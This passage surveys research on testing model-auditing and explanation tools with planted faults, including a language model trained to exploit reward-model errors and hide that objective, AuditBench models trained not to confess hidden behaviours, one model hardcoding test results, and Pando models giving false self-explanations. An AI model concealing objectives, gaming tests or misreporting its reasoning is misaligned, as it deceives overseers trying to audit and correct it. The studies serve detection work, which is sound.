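METR could not check its account of the Hugging Face attack against a known answer, because nobody had deliberately given the agents their motive. To have a known answer when they test explanation methods, researchers plant a fault themselves. They give some investigators the faulty system and an explanation tool, give others only the system, and compare the results. Like the unchanged reruns in counterfactual replay, the group without the tool shows how many investigators would have succeeded anyway. Most of these tests measure only whether investigators find the fault, not whether they repair it.

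### Faults that people had to spot

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues sorted faults by where they enter a system. The training data may be misleading, for example if every photo of a wolf also shows snow. The model may be damaged, for example if someone has reset some of its weights to random numbers. Or the finished model may receive the wrong kind of input, such as a photo of a shoe given to a classifier of handwritten digits.

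The saliency maps tested could reveal a misleading background, but they did not reliably reveal wrongly labelled training examples. When a model was given a kind of input it had not been trained on, its maps sometimes looked much like those from a model trained on that kind, so inspecting them would not expose the problem. When people had to identify faulty models, they relied mainly on the models' predictions and made little use of the maps.

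Counterfactuals did better with the Space Invaders agent that could not see its own ship. In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021), Olson and colleagues showed people this agent and a normal one, and asked which was flawed. The success rate was 57% without counterfactuals and 90% with them. Guessing would be right about half the time, so people seem to have learned very little from watching the agents play. Practice may account for part of the improvement, since the same people judged the agents both with and without counterfactuals.

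Examples in *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) suggest that the player's ship revealed the flaw. The altered states for a normal agent sometimes change the ship, but those for the flawed agent do not. This difference is easier to notice with a normal agent for comparison, which a developer with one faulty agent may not have.

*Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) warned that results from such tests might not hold in real use, and proposed a shared collection of misleading datasets and faulty models. Researchers have since built large collections of faulty language models, and often use AI agents to investigate them.

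### Four teams and a hidden objective

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, planted a fault that was harder to see. Many language models learn from a reward model, a second model that imitates human ratings and scores their answers. The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to answers that recommend seeing a doctor. They then trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku in two stages:

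1. The model read invented articles, memos and other documents that described all 52 errors.
2. It received rewards for exploiting 47 of the errors. This stage also included questions designed to expose the objective, and the model learned to keep it hidden.

The finished model exploited the other five errors too, although it had never received a reward for doing so. It also exploited new errors that it read about in a prompt. This suggests that it had learned a general objective of doing whatever it had read would score well with reward models.

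Four teams who knew nothing about this training then looked for the fault. The last column gives the team members' combined working time until they found the invented errors.

| Team | Access | What led to the discovery | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | A feature for reward-model errors | 1.5 |
| 2 | The same | Conversations, then the same kind of feature | 31 |
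| 3 | Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | Conversations and keyword searches | 10 |
| 4 | Conversations only | Nothing | over 70 |

The first three teams succeeded because their training data contained the invented documents, about 450 among 4.5 million texts. Team 3 got its clues by prefilling, which means writing the first words of the model's answer and letting the model continue. Its opening suggested a private note about what the model should not mention, and some continuations referred to reward models and an Oxford study. The team found the documents through a fictional name that recurred in them, but it was about to search for "reward model" anyway.

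Team 4 identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours. It could have succeeded in principle, since the model would describe the invented Oxford study when asked about it, but nobody on the team knew about the study.

The fastest team used a sparse autoencoder, but this is weak evidence for the tool. Teams 1 and 2 began as a single team, which the organisers split after one member found the documents in 90 minutes, so that the others could continue. This auditor had entered a sentence about an AI model with potentially concerning behaviours and read through almost 200 of the features that the sentence activated. Marks and colleagues later used the same sentence to search the training data for texts with a similar meaning, without using the audited model, and one of the invented documents came 20th. The features still had an advantage in other cases, because they also responded to examples of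 the behaviour, such as a recipe with unexpected chocolate, where the search by meaning usually failed.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the audit with AI agents, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 because it lacked information about the original study. With plain-language descriptions from a natural language autoencoder, the agents could find the objective without any training data, though only in the small share of attempts reported earlier. The autoencoder started as a copy of the altered model, so its weights already held the information even though its own training did not include the invented documents. A sparse autoencoder trained on the same general text did not help. It had features for single habits, such as adding chocolate, but none for errors in reward models.

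The descriptions did not help when the agents could search the texts from the first stage of training. Agents often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately. Agents that could search the data from both stages did worse, because they expected the fault to come from the later stage and mostly looked there.

### Tools that work alone but not in an investigation

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, tested such effects on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. They trained each version to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only praise to researchers from Anthropic. They taught each behaviour in two ways, through example conversations and through documents that described it. They then used a weaker or a stronger method to train the models not to confess (14 × 2 ×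 2 = 56).

The investigator, a small model called Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each faulty model, usually with one extra tool, and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess described it. The researchers did 16 runs for every combination of model and tool.

| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, user sampling or prefilling | 34.5% to 35.0% |
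| Text completion with a helper model | 58.0% |
| User sampling with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Records from Petri, another auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text outside the usual chat format. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message instead of its own. Neither requires access to the model's internals. The helper is a second language model that writes many varied prompts, runs them all and returns the answers.

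Tools that read or change activations clearly raised the average success rate in only one of the four groups. For models that had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confession, the rate rose from 40.2% to 46.9%. The tools made almost no difference for models that had learned from conversations and received the same weaker training. They lowered the rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points for models that had received the stronger training.

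Some tools had produced good evidence in separate tests but did not help the investigator. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap, and there appear from their records to be several causes. The investigator often ignored useful tools. It never tried plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Other tools distracted it with false leads. For example, models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have, and the investigator spent its time on these.

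Relevant evidence helps only if it leads the investigator to the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test results. A sparse autoencoder revealed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. The same tool helped in another case, where the investigator discovered a model's bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs with the sparse autoencoder and 1 of 16 without it. Other methods worked better, with the investigator succeeding in 14 runs with an activation oracle and 15 with prefilling and a helper.

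A more capable investigator might make better use of these tools, so the gap may partly reflect the limits of Haiku 4.5. The improvement from adding a helper also suggests this, since the helper does work the investigator could have done itself.

### Comparing tools with the model's own explanation

An investigator can also ask a model for its reasons. If the model explains itself truthfully, a tool that examines its internals may add nothing, even if the tool is accurate. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) therefore controlled whether the explanations were true.

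The experiment used 720 versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, each trained to make a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to buy a particular car, from ten pieces of information. Each version learned a different decision tree that used between one and four of the ten. A third of the versions also learned to explain their decision trees correctly. Another third learned to give false explanations based on entirely different information, and the rest learned no explanations.

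Every investigator received the same ten decisions by a model, plus at most one other source of information. GPT-5.1 worked out a rule from this material, and GPT-4.1 applied the rule to 90 new cases. The table shows the percentage of cases in which GPT-4.1's answer matched the model's decision.

| Additional information | No explanation learned | True explanation learned | False explanation learned |
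|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Plain gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

The model's own explanation was the best source when it was true and the worst when it was false. Only the two gradient-based methods consistently improved on the ten decisions alone. Relevance patching is a refined way of using gradients to estimate how much each part of the input affects the answer. A simple program that tried decision trees consistent with the ten decisions scored 76.3% to 78.5% without using the model's internals. It had the advantage of searching only trees, and the rule was a tree.

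Zhong and colleagues examined what the tools' scores depended on. Whether a piece of information belonged to the hidden rule explained about 56% of the variation in scores from relevance patching, but at most 2.3% for the logit lens and the sparse autoencoders. The logit lens scores depended mostly on which piece of information it was, such as the car's colour, regardless of whether the model used it.

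The researchers also prove a limit on how much any tool can help an ideal investigator:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(½ × *I*),

where *I* is the information that the tool's output provides about the model's decision, beyond what the investigator already has. If *I* is 0 the tool cannot help, and if it is 0.02 (in natural units) the gain is at most √0.01 = 0.1, or ten percentage points.

Accuracy may understate the value of relevance patching for repairs. With the most complicated rules, the technique raised accuracy only from 57.2% to 60.8%, because the investigator still had to guess the exact thresholds. But the score for naming the right pieces of information rose from 34.0 to 56.7 out of 100. A bank that wants to penalise its model for using postcodes needs to know that the model uses them, but doesn't need to know the threshold.

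### Scoring the repaired system

Rachum and colleagues plan a benchmark, EvalXRL, that would measure repairs directly. An AI coding agent would receive a broken reinforcement learning agent, its source code and one explanation method. The coding agent could use the method repeatedly, change the code and retrain the broken agent before submitting a repair. The proposed faults include those from the treasure grid.

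| Task | Planted faults |
|---|---|
| Treasure grid | A discount factor of 0.3; clipped rewards; a large treasure worth 1.5 instead of 10; a penalty per step that makes the agent stay near small treasures |
| Cooling a data centre | Training on summer weather before use in winter; a sensor that reads 5°C too high; a reward that the agent can exploit by constantly changing the settings |
| Controlling traffic lights | Training on light traffic before use in the rush hour; a reward that the agent can exploit by constantly switching the lights |

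The repair score is

(performance after repair − performance when broken) / (performance without the fault − performance when broken),

limited to the range from 0 to 1. Suppose an agent earns 10 points without the fault and 2 with it. A coder who has no explanation method raises this to 6, for a score of 4/8 = 0.5. A coder with the method raises it to 8 and scores 0.75, so the method has contributed 0.25. If a misleading explanation led to a repair that earned only 1 point, the score would be −0.125 before the limit turned it into 0. Rachum and colleagues therefore also plan to report the score without the limit.

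The test has two control coders. One has no method, and the other receives a plain description of the fault. The second coder's score shows roughly how much a perfect diagnosis would help. It may still be below 1, since knowing what is wrong does not guarantee a successful repair. The paper presents only the design and hypotheses, and leaves the first experiments to a follow-up paper.

The coder's access to the source code could make some of the comparisons uninformative. A discount factor of 0.3 is a single number in the training code, so a good coding agent may notice it without any explanation. Every method would then appear useless for this fault, even if it could help someone who had only the trained agent. Winter weather and rush-hour traffic are better tests in this respect, because the code contains no error.

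A repair can work without anyone understanding the fault, as with the forced first move in the treasure grid. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), from Anthropic's fellows programme, describes AI agents that repaired language models by proposing training methods and data. The agents worked on ten kinds of failure that benchmarks can measure, including deception. Their best methods significantly reduced the targeted failures and largely preserved the models' general abilities. The improvements also appeared on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer conversations and in models up to 4.7 times larger.

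The agents' goal was to improve benchmark scores, which they could do without finding out why a model deceived anyone. Aiming for better scores makes sense when developers can already measure the failure, but it would not have helped Team 4, which had no benchmark for a fault it had not discovered.

As part of the study, 28 experienced researchers also developed methods for the same benchmarks, and the best automated methods outperformed theirs. But the researchers had at most eight hours each and produced one-shot methods, whereas the comparison used the agents' strongest results. Choosing the best of several attempts favours whoever can make more of them. The comparison therefore does not show how the researchers would have done with time to test and revise their ideas. Starting the agents from the human ideas did not improve their results.

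### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

The way researchers plant a fault can make it unusually easy to find. Minder, Dumas and colleagues demonstrated this in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) with 33 models fine-tuned on narrow material, such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 ordinary web texts and calculated

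δ = average of (fine-tuned activations − original activations)

for each of the first five tokens. The texts had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. But when the researchers added δ to the model's activations, it wrote text that resembled its training material. One model had learned to love cats. When they asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered model brought up a "cozy cat coffee".

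An AI investigator that received these results and could ask five questions identified at least the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. Without the results, it did so for 39%, even with 50 questions. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left few or no traces. The traces faded when the researchers mixed unrelated text into the fine-tuning data. With equal amounts of both, no investigator's average grade was higher than the grade for naming the general subject. However, some models then learned the planted facts less well.

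This may partly explain the differences between the models in AuditBench. Half of the example conversations used to train its models were ordinary ones without the hidden behaviour, and models trained on the conversations were harder to audit than models trained on documents. Across all tools, the average success rate was 51.3% for the easiest group and 22.2% for the hardest. A tool that works well on models trained only on documents about their own fault would therefore probably work less well on a fault that arose naturally.

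Planting a rule can also put a tool at a disadvantage. The sparse autoencoders in Pando came from an existing collection for Gemma 2, made before the rules were planted. They may therefore lack features for those rules, even if they have features for habits the model acquired in its original training. Zhong and colleagues argue that tools that fail in such a simple setting are unlikely to succeed in a real audit. That is plausible when the audit involves finding a complicated rule, but less certain when the tool had no chance to learn features for the planted rule.

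Developers could reduce both problems by reusing natural faults whose causes they have since found, such as ChatGPT's references to goblins, which a reward had encouraged. They would give the old model to new investigators, some with a tool and some without. Any AI investigators would have to be models whose training data did not cover the case. Rachum and colleagues cite a test in which Claude Opus 4.1 listed the parts of a well-known circuit from memory, so an AI investigator might appear to discover a cause that was already in its training data.
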